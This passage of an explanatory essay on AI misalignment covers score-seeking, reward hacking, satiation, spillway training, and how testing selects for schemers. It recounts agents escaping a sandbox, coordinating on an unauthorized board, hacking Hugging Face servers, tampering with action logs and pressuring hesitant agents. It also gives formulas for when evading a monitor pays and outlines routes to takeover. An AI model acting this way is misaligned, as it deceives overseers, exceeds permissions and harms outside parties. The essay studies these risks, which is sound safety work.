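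Experiments with games give some idea of how current models behave. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a repeated public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pool but each player does better by keeping its own money. The experimenters told four models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. What the models were told changed how much they cooperated, so beliefs about who else is involved matter, but the experiment doesn't show that models generally cooperate more with copies of themselves.

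More reasoning can increase free riding. In an experiment by Shirado and Li that SciTechDaily reported, adding five or six reasoning steps cut cooperation nearly in half. In mixed groups, the selfish behavior of reasoning models spread and reduced the collective performance of cooperative, nonreasoning models by 81%. But models are not always selfish. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which some models tried to keep others from being shut down.

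None of these experiments established that the models wanted a score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also warns that agents may cooperate in a simulation only because they are bad at strategy, which would make their good behavior falsely reassuring. A failure to collude could be falsely reassuring too, because instances that can't work out a joint plan today may manage it when they plan better.

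### Satiation

Developers can change the calculation by offering the AI the high scores it seeks. In the example, they could guarantee every instance a score of 10 for acceptable behavior. The joint plan is still worth 10(1 − d), so any chance of detection makes it worth less than the guarantee.

This works only as far as the AI believes the promise. If it puts probability c on developers keeping their word, and otherwise expects 8 for honest work, then acceptable behavior is worth 8 + 2c. Contributing to the plan pays when

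d < 0.2 · (1 − c)

An AI that completely disbelieves the promise joins if the chance of detection is below 20%, as before. The threshold falls to 10% at 50% belief and to zero at full belief.

Mallen develops this idea in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which compares such wants to human hunger. A good person can be motivated by hunger, even though it isn't a moral motive. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure nobody has to. Mallen proposes that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that takes little to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and possibly add a small bonus for good work.

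A desire for a high score is among the easiest for developers to satisfy. Even an AI that wants training to reinforce its behavior could be easy to satisfy, because developers can compute the update with maximum reward and never deploy the resulting weights. An influence-seeker that wants to do the company's most important work is much riskier to satisfy, because doing so would put a misaligned AI in a sensitive position. A schemer might accept reward and remain unsatisfied, because it wants the reward only as a step toward power.

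To find out how much an AI wants, developers could offer it two options on a real task. One is a guaranteed outcome, such as a certain score. The other is a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it likes best, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the guaranteed outcome until the AI is roughly indifferent, and then provide that outcome throughout deployment. If all of the AI's unintended wants are cheap, it should not try to take control unless

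its chance of success > 0.99 × its confidence that developers will keep the promise

An AI that is 95% confident in the developers would need a 94% chance of success, while one that is 50% confident would need only about 50%. The procedure works best for wants that apply separately to each task. If an AI wants the company to store its weights permanently, developers can't honestly try different offers, because they will either store the weights or not.

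Mallen tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing the model a draft of the proposal. The model could choose either a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own. A summary of its reasoning included the statement that it was not a reward-seeker "that secretly wants a number to go up". The denial may have been accurate, or the model may have treated such a want as shameful. Two attempts are too few to tell, and a desire for a score might not appear in a conversation about charity.

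### The limits of satiation

Satisfying one of an AI's wants gives its other motives more influence, which helps if those motives are good. Mallen compares an AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer while the trainer controls the food but is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it finds food elsewhere. Much safety research is hard to check, so an AI that wants a high score may produce work that only looks good. An AI that already has its score can concentrate on the actual problem, if it cares about it.

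Satiation could do harm if the AI's other motives are bad. Mallen imagines an AI whose motivation is 90% easily satisfied wants and 10% dangerous ambition. Once developers satisfy those wants, almost all of its remaining motivation is ambition. The satisfied wants still restrain it somewhat, because developers would stop satisfying them if they caught it misbehaving. But before relying on satiation, developers would want good evidence that the AI has no serious ambition, which is harder to get than evidence that it wants high scores.

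Satiating the AI may also make it less useful. A coding agent might try again after its tenth failed test because it wants reward. Some reviewers of Mallen's proposal expected almost no loss of usefulness, while others expected enough to ruin the idea. Mallen argues that a large loss would be informative, because an AI that coherently pursued its score would keep working for the bonus. One that stopped trying probably has less unified motives and would be less able to seize control. Developers could train the AI to work hard while satiated, but it might then adapt to the rewards used to satiate it and stop valuing them.

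If developers can satisfy an AI with small rewards, an outsider or another AI might also win it over by promising reward. Satiation reduces this risk by leaving rivals less to offer. Mallen doesn't expect satiation to work indefinitely, because an AI far more powerful than humans might find it more reliable to take what it wants than to depend on their continued goodwill.

### Spillway design

Satiation would be easier if developers knew in advance what the AI wanted. In Redwood Research's post on "spillway" motivations, Anders Woodruff and Mallen propose giving the AI a harmless wish to score well on the current task. A dam's spillway carries away excess water before it can damage the dam, and this wish is meant to provide a similarly safe outlet for the pressure from faulty rewards.

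Before reinforcement learning, developers use training documents, example transcripts or the written description of the AI's character to teach the model that it wants a high score and that acting on this wish in training is acceptable if an honest attempt can't earn full marks. When the model hacks its reward during reinforcement learning, training should strengthen this wish rather than a tendency toward deception or a desire for power, because the wish already explains the hack. In deployment, developers tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever happens. The wish should then have no effect, leaving the model's other motives to guide it.

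A model in training that can't pass its tests might exit the program early to get the score. In deployment, it would reason that it has the score anyway, so it would try to fix the program and tell the user if it failed. For this to work, the model's wish for score must be easy to satisfy, and the model must believe what developers say about scoring. It should also care only about its current task, ignore scores offered by outsiders, and keep the same motives over a long deployment.

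Spillway design resembles inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. Inoculation prompting depends on the model attending to the instruction that permits hacking. Since the instruction never changes, reinforcement learning may teach the model to ignore it and hack everywhere. Spillway design is meant to change what the model associates with hacking before any hacking occurs. Developers could use both techniques.

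Woodruff and Mallen list several drawbacks. Describing the wish might make hacking start earlier and happen more often. The model might tie the skills it learns to the pursuit of a score and use them less once it has a score. A unified wish could also make it better at planning in new situations than a collection of reflexes would. The most serious problem may be that the wish alone is enough to earn full reward. It could crowd out the good motives that are supposed to take over in deployment, and later training in good values might only teach the model to produce whatever scores well.

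### First results

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports the first experiments. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with downloadable weights, on programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer. A program had to pass every test to earn reward, so correct solutions earned nothing. The prompt showed all the tests, which made the answers easy to hardcode.

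Before this training, the model read synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a spillway motivation. It then trained on 200 "warm start" examples in which PRISM-4, without a guaranteed score, reasoned about wanting one and decided to hack. The researchers told the model in its prompt that its wish for a score was unsatisfied during reinforcement learning, and that it was satisfied during the final test on held-out problems. The table compares the results with those of inoculation prompts.

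| Method | Approximate hacking rate in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway design with the warm start | 10% |
| Spillway design without the warm start | 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt, which asks the model to hack | 50% |
| Specific inoculation prompt, which asks it to hardcode the answers | 0% |

The 10% result shows that a model can hack regularly in training and still mostly stop when its prompt changes. It doesn't show that spillway design is better than inoculation, because the inoculated models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The specific prompt did best, but developers can use it only if they know which hack to expect. The warm start had a similar advantage, since its examples used the same kind of hack that the model later learned.

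It is also unclear whether the model had a desire for developers to satisfy. When told it was "unsatiated", the model still hacked on simple problems with correct tests, although an honest solution would have earned the same score. This looks more like a rule linking the word "unsatiated" to hacking than a desire for a score. Readers of the post raised a similar concern, that the habit might have failed to carry over to a different prompt. One suggested using almost the same prompt in training and testing and changing only a few words, such as whether the guaranteed score is 0 or 1. Another wanted to see the warm start without the documents, to learn whether they contributed anything.

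After the warm start, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied, so the researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning had less left to teach it. They found six runs that didn't fit this pattern, though they had picked them out from 95. Every training problem was also faulty, so the training taught nothing useful, and leaving the model untrained would have been best. They plan to test whether the method works when training also improves the model's abilities.

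### What the AI has to know

Joint plans and deals both assume that an AI knows what it wants and can estimate the outcome of each option. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

| What the AI lacks | A joint plan with other instances | A deal with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which work shares its score | It may help instances that can't benefit it, or refuse to help its allies | Little changes if the promise covers its current task |
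| A good estimate of detection | It may join a plan that is likely to fail | It may reject a fair offer because it overrates its chances |
| Knowledge of its own motives | It can't predict whether it would repay its helpers | It can't tell developers what to offer |
| A goal behind its behavior, because it acts from habit | It is unlikely to attempt a new kind of plan | The offer changes nothing |
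| Trust in developers | It sees more to gain from the plan | It turns the offer down |

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* describes AIs that are less confident than their human overseers that the AIs will behave very badly in future. Such an AI might be a sincere assistant now and not know that it would try to seize power if it got the chance. Developers can't negotiate with it over that future behavior, because it doesn't expect to behave that way and would see no reason to ask for anything in return. Mallen's procedure partly avoids this problem by relying on what an AI chooses in real tasks instead of what it reports about itself, but the AI still has to face a choice that activates the motive to seize power.

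Habits are harder to influence this way. An AI that always exits the program when a test fails isn't trying to get anything, so a guaranteed score gives it no reason to stop. For the same reason, it is poorly suited to conspiring with other AIs. Developers can try to train such habits away, and Woodruff and Mallen expect them to be easier to spot than a flexible motive.

Some hacking may come from an internal state resembling desperation, rather than from a goal or a fixed habit. *Breaking Bad* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which such a state made a model hack more, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its text. A guaranteed score might relieve that state, but if failing at the task itself causes it, the state could persist even when the model gets full marks.

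Even an AI that understands itself perfectly may distrust its developers' offers. The late o3 checkpoint, which sometimes dismissed the threat of human review as a bluff, could just as easily dismiss a promise. An AI also has good reason for doubt, because its developers control much of what it believes, including any memory that they kept earlier promises. To reduce this distrust, Woodruff and Mallen's draft prompt lets the model read its own scoring function, which always returns the maximum score. Mallen also recommends that developers keep their promises even in experiments, because AIs that learn during deployment will probably discover any lies and stop believing later offers.

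## What kinds of misalignment should we expect instead?

If AIs had perfect situational awareness, the most worrying kind of misaligned AI would be a schemer that behaves well until it can safely take power. AIs with limited awareness are more likely to want their current work to be judged favorably, and to misbehave in ways that people can often see. This misalignment is less dangerous at first, but it could still lead to people losing control of AI.

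### Two forecasts

Under the behavioral selection model, reward-seekers and well-fitted kludges can earn as much reward as schemers, so the model does not specifically predict schemers even when the AI has full situational awareness. But full awareness does remove schemers' main disadvantage, which is their tendency to mistake traps for real opportunities. Limited awareness favors habits and goals closer to the rewarded behavior.

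| | Full awareness: a schemer | Limited awareness: a score-seeker with many habits |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | An outcome in the distant future | A good verdict on the current task |
| Cooperation between instances | Easy if they share the goal | Harder unless they share a score |
| Behavior under inspection | Looks aligned | Cheats where it expects the grader to miss it, and sometimes guesses wrong |
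| Reaction to getting caught later | Avoids it, because it needs to stay deployed | Cares little once it has its score |

Shortsighted AIs tend to reveal themselves because the current task is their only chance to get what they want. For the same reason, they have little motive to sabotage safety research now to gain power years later. Influence-seekers are an exception, since they have reason to hide their own misbehavior and perhaps that of other instances.

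Developers may not fix misbehavior even when they can see it. In Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seeking risks, Mallen warns that the misbehavior may never look bad enough to make developers stop and find the cause. They may carry on with AIs they already suspect are misaligned.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Mallen describes four routes from fitness-seeking to catastrophe and stresses that the analysis is speculative. The most immediate is what Mallen calls Potemkin work, which only looks good. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. Capabilities research is fairly easy to check, because developers can see whether a benchmark score rises. Safety research and long-term strategy are much harder to judge. A company that hands all of this work to AIs might therefore make rapid progress on capabilities while its safety work gives it false confidence.

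An AI may also sincerely try to do good safety research and fail because its training gave it little useful feedback on such tasks. Mallen considers whether sloppy AIs might even help if safety depends mostly on human researchers, by slowing development and giving them more time. Developers could improve the work by rewarding it more accurately near the end of training, since fitness-seekers should adapt quickly to a new standard. But developers would still need a standard that the AI can't satisfy with work that merely looks good.

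An AI's motives could also change during deployment. One instance might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an ambitious task. Another might need to hide an earlier lie, and then hide the evidence of hiding it. Or a reward-seeker might realize that its work no longer earns any reward, and need to choose something else to pursue. Such changes could matter even if they are rare. If each of 10,000 instances independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

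An instance with a long-term goal has reason to recruit other instances, for example by writing to a memory file that they read. A score-seeker has much less reason to care what future instances want, so the long-term goal may become dominant. Testing the AI at the start of deployment wouldn't reveal this spread. Mallen proposes an exercise in which a team of testers controls only a small share of an AI's actions and tries to make the misalignment spread to the rest.

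The third route is manipulation. A rival that can promise high scores may win over a fitness-seeker that developers haven't already satiated. The rival could be another AI with a long-term goal, and its promise would be believable if its plan to take power seemed likely to work. Mallen also considers a stranger possibility, that an AI might help whoever it expects to hold power later, without any communication between them, in the hope that they will reward past help. Mallen is quite uncertain about this possibility.

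Finally, an AI might take control to secure the result it wants. People can easily give an AI a high score, but they are unpredictable, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find force more reliable. Mallen is somewhat skeptical that a desire for reward on one episode would directly motivate an AI to take over the whole world, but a smaller step could lead there. The AI might first run copies of itself on the company's computers without monitoring. It would then have something serious to hide, and the copies could plan how to hide it without being watched.

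These routes require very different levels of ability. Taking control by force would require far more ability than current systems have, and AIs that powerful may no longer be fitness-seekers. Potemkin work requires no new abilities, and Greenblatt has already seen something similar from Claude models on long projects.

### The Hugging Face incident

A 2026 incident at OpenAI is a test of these forecasts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test in July got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They communicated through an unauthorized message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller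 part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents found a way to produce their flags without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the benchmark's published paper and code that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for a way to fool it.

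They were wrong, because OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check the method. The agents continued the attack for days after they had the correct flags, which did nothing for their scores. OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame", meaning a mistaken attempt to reason about the evaluation itself. In the terms of the behavioral selection model, the agents had false beliefs about the consequences of their actions. They were cheating to pass the test, and they broke into another company's servers because they were mistaken about what passing required.

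Accounts of the attack differ on what the agents hoped to find. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions, while the outside investigators thought they mainly wanted to learn about the grader. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". None of these accounts suggests that the agents had a long-term plan to gain power.

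### Was it score-seeking?

Redwood Research judged early on that the incident looked like score-seeking. The agents pursued a high score on a single evaluation regardless of their instructions, side effects or later consequences. A schemer would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous attack.

The later outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), partly supports this. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never people.

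But some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, which a pure score-seeker would have no reason to do. They may have done so partly because recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose. One recruiter argued that its target had already spoiled its own chance of a valid score. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from training in which they worked together. The agents may therefore have had a kludge of motives that combined a desire for a high score with a trained habit of cooperation. The theoretical obstacles to cooperation among score-seekers would do little to stop agents with such mixed motives from cooperating.

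The incident also included mild versions of two of Mallen's routes. In the first, agents' aims changed during their work. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". In the second, one agent put pressure on another. After an agent hesitated because it recognized that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Neither case shows an agent adopting a lasting goal of its own. One agent refused in writing, calling the attack "clearly unethical", but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

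The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test whether a copy acting as a monitor would have reported the attack, as one would expect of a score-seeker. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous transcripts, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

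The attack is also relevant to whether AIs will invent new strategies to reach familiar goals. Mallen had doubted that a trained AI would seize power even if that best served its goal, because its ordinary habits might hold it back. Redwood guessed that OpenAI had never rewarded a model for breaking into another company. If so, the attack is evidence against Mallen's doubt.

OpenAI's report makes the behavior look less new. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. In another example, an agent exploited an unknown flaw in a testing interface, copied the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a high reward. The Hugging Face attack extended this pattern to a much larger target, but it still went further than one would expect from a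 narrow habit of editing test files. It is therefore moderate evidence that an AI can pursue a familiar goal in ways its training never covered.

### When breaking a rule pays

Agents don't need a long-term goal for training to teach them to break rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Reward optimization favors breaking the rule when doing so brings more expected reward, after penalties, than following it. A simple way to write this condition is

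(p_b − p_f) · R > d · F

Here p_b and p_f are the agent's chances of success if it breaks or follows the rule, R is the reward for success, d is the chance that the monitor catches a violation, and F is the penalty.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for succeeding and loses 30 if it is caught breaking a rule. It succeeds 20% of the time if it follows the rule and 80% of the time if it breaks it. Breaking the rule then gains 6 points on average before the penalty, so the agent scores higher by breaking it whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If the task is impossible to do honestly, the gain rises to 8 points and the threshold rises to about 27%. This helps explain why agents are so strongly tempted to break rules on impossible tasks.

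With the same numbers, more training can make an agent less safe. At a detection rate of 25%, training on the ordinary task discourages violations. If the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor and the rate falls to 5%, the same training starts to encourage them. Developers can improve the monitor, but Baum warns that this leads to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable.

This selection works on the rewards the agent actually receives, so the agent doesn't have to calculate the odds. Baum argues that it can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what its developers want. It can also favor motivated reasoning, even if no grader reads the reasoning. When an agent convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply, breaks the rule and earns more reward, training strengthens the reasoning along with the action. The agent that copied the program in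 OpenAI's training briefly wondered whether this was a problem for the integrity of the grading, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

Incentives don't explain everything, though. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on coding tasks where a rule conflicted with a measure of success. Two Claude models favored the rule without further instruction, and the other five models favored the measure. Stating the rule clearly worked on all seven models, but threatening review deterred only one. An agent that cared only about penalties should have responded more to the threat. The result doesn't rule out score-seeking, because a score-seeker might treat the clearer rule as part of the grading criteria. Clear rules don't always work, either. The ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, but hundreds of them spent days trying to get around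 this restriction.

### Testing as a second round of selection

The simplest form of the behavioral selection model has no step between training and deployment. In practice, companies test an AI before they release it, and may discard or retrain it if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this puts conflicting pressures on misaligned AIs, which may have to hack their reward to do well in training but look honest to pass the tests. One such test is to truthfully offer an AI a reward for bad behavior, which can expose a reward-seeker but probably not a schemer or an influence-seeker.

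This example uses invented numbers to show which motivations remain after such tests. It converts the final shares from the earlier worked example into 100 candidate models, each with one motivation. Developers give every candidate three independent tests and discard any that fail at least one. The table shows the chance of passing each test and the mix of motivations among the remaining candidates.

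| Motivation | Before testing | Chance of passing each test | Survivors if schemers recognize tests | Survivors if schemers often fail to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 31% | 95% | 81% | 95% |
| Kludge | 41% | 30% | 3% | 4% |
| Reward-seeker | 21% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Schemer | 7% | 90% or 30% | 15% | 0.7% |

The tests work well in both cases, in that most of the surviving models have the intended motivation. But if schemers recognize the tests, their share doubles even as visible misbehavior almost disappears. The tests remove models that hide their motivations badly but do little to separate honest models from skilled schemers.

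The result also depends on how many candidates are aligned before testing. In the earlier example, 200 training updates with a faulty reward left the intended motivation with only about a 2% share. If developers applied the same three tests to that mix, about two-thirds of the candidates that passed would be schemers that recognize tests. Better rewards in training therefore make testing more trustworthy. Testing is also more trustworthy when it examines a model's internal activity, if the model can't control how that activity looks.

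Developers who respond to a failure by training the same model against the behavior they saw may teach it to hide that behavior. They have a better chance of getting an aligned model if they discard it, correct the reward that caused the problem, and train a replacement. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) argues that penalties favor concealed cheating over open cheating when hiding lowers reward by less than the penalty it avoids. Suppose a monitor catches open cheating 80% of the time and concealed cheating 10% of the time, and the penalty is 10 points. Hiding then avoids 7 points of penalty on average, so training favors it unless the added effort or lost performance outweighs those 7 points. The paper cautions that the Hugging Face incident doesn't establish that this kind of selection took place.

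*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues more broadly that training can penalize only the violations that someone notices, so penalties can't distinguish an AI that always follows a rule from one that follows it only when a violation would be noticed. If training offers chances to gain from unnoticed violations, the second AI gets more reward. The argument fails if developers can score all of an AI's behavior accurately, but the paper calls that unrealistic. The argument also covers only the effects of reward, so the implicit prior could still favor the AI that always follows the rule.

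Mallen expects each round of training against visible misbehavior to leave motives that are more patient and harder to notice than the last. Inoculation prompting might weaken this effect, though how well it works at scale is uncertain.

### Reflection and culture

Reflection may shape the motives of powerful AIs more than selection in training does. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, praised the behavioral selection model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on such AIs' motives. Mallen later agreed that this was the model's most important omission and wrote that reflection might even be the main cause of AI motivations.

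An AI can reason its way to a goal that never affected its behavior in training. For example, a reward-seeker might learn that its work will never earn reward again. It could then fall back on a habit of helping users, imagine that it is still in training, or decide that some larger project is worth pursuing. AIs that would respond in each of these ways might have earned the same reward in training, so we can't use a graph of what training reinforced to predict which conclusion the AI will reach. We may still be able to use the graph to learn something about the motives the AI starts from.

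Culture raises a similar problem. People learn many of their motives from one another, and evolution in the ancestral environment explains those motives poorly. AIs could also pass ideas to one another through shared files and memory. Mallen and Shlegeris cite the period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, as the persona spread through text that later instances read. Ideas that spread this way may not be the ones that training rewarded. Some people worry that long-term goals have an advantage here, because AIs with such goals have the strongest reason to spread them.

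Experiments show that bad practices can spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when they worked alone. After a team's shared record showed one cheat that the system had accepted, cheating spread through the team, although every agent's instructions prohibited it. In larger experiments, it spread from neighbor to neighbor through networks of 256 agents. Many agents wrote that they were copying the cheat because the system had accepted it, as a score-seeker might. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which is a poor way to seek a score and suggests that simple imitation played a part.

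Copying a trick is a much smaller change than adopting a new goal. Mallen expects culture to explain a large part of AI motivation once AIs are stable enough to sustain a culture, but thinks current systems tend to break down over very long stretches of work as uncorrected errors accumulate. The message board in the Hugging Face incident lasted for days, and the agents using it developed shared customs, such as asking others to wait while one agent worked. In the confusion, agents also disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

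### If awareness keeps rising

Better situational awareness would bring the forecast closer to the idealized model. Schemers would lose less reward to false opportunities, and tests would catch fewer of them. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. This may be an early sign of AIs that adjust to being tested, though the experiment did not show its motivations.

Greater situational awareness would make schemers more viable but not inevitable. In training, even a perfectly informed schemer gets no more reward than a perfectly informed reward-seeker. If AIs learn to seek scores while their awareness is still limited, that motive could already have most of the influence by the time scheming becomes practical. Developers who keep removing the misbehavior they can see would push AIs more strongly toward hidden motives. Reflection and culture could push AIs toward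 or away from such motives.

Score-seekers would also become harder to notice. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been better informed, they would have known that the grader checked only the flag. They could have cheated, submitted the flag and stopped, without breaking into another company. The harm would have been much smaller, but OpenAI might have recorded a high score and never learned how the agents got it.
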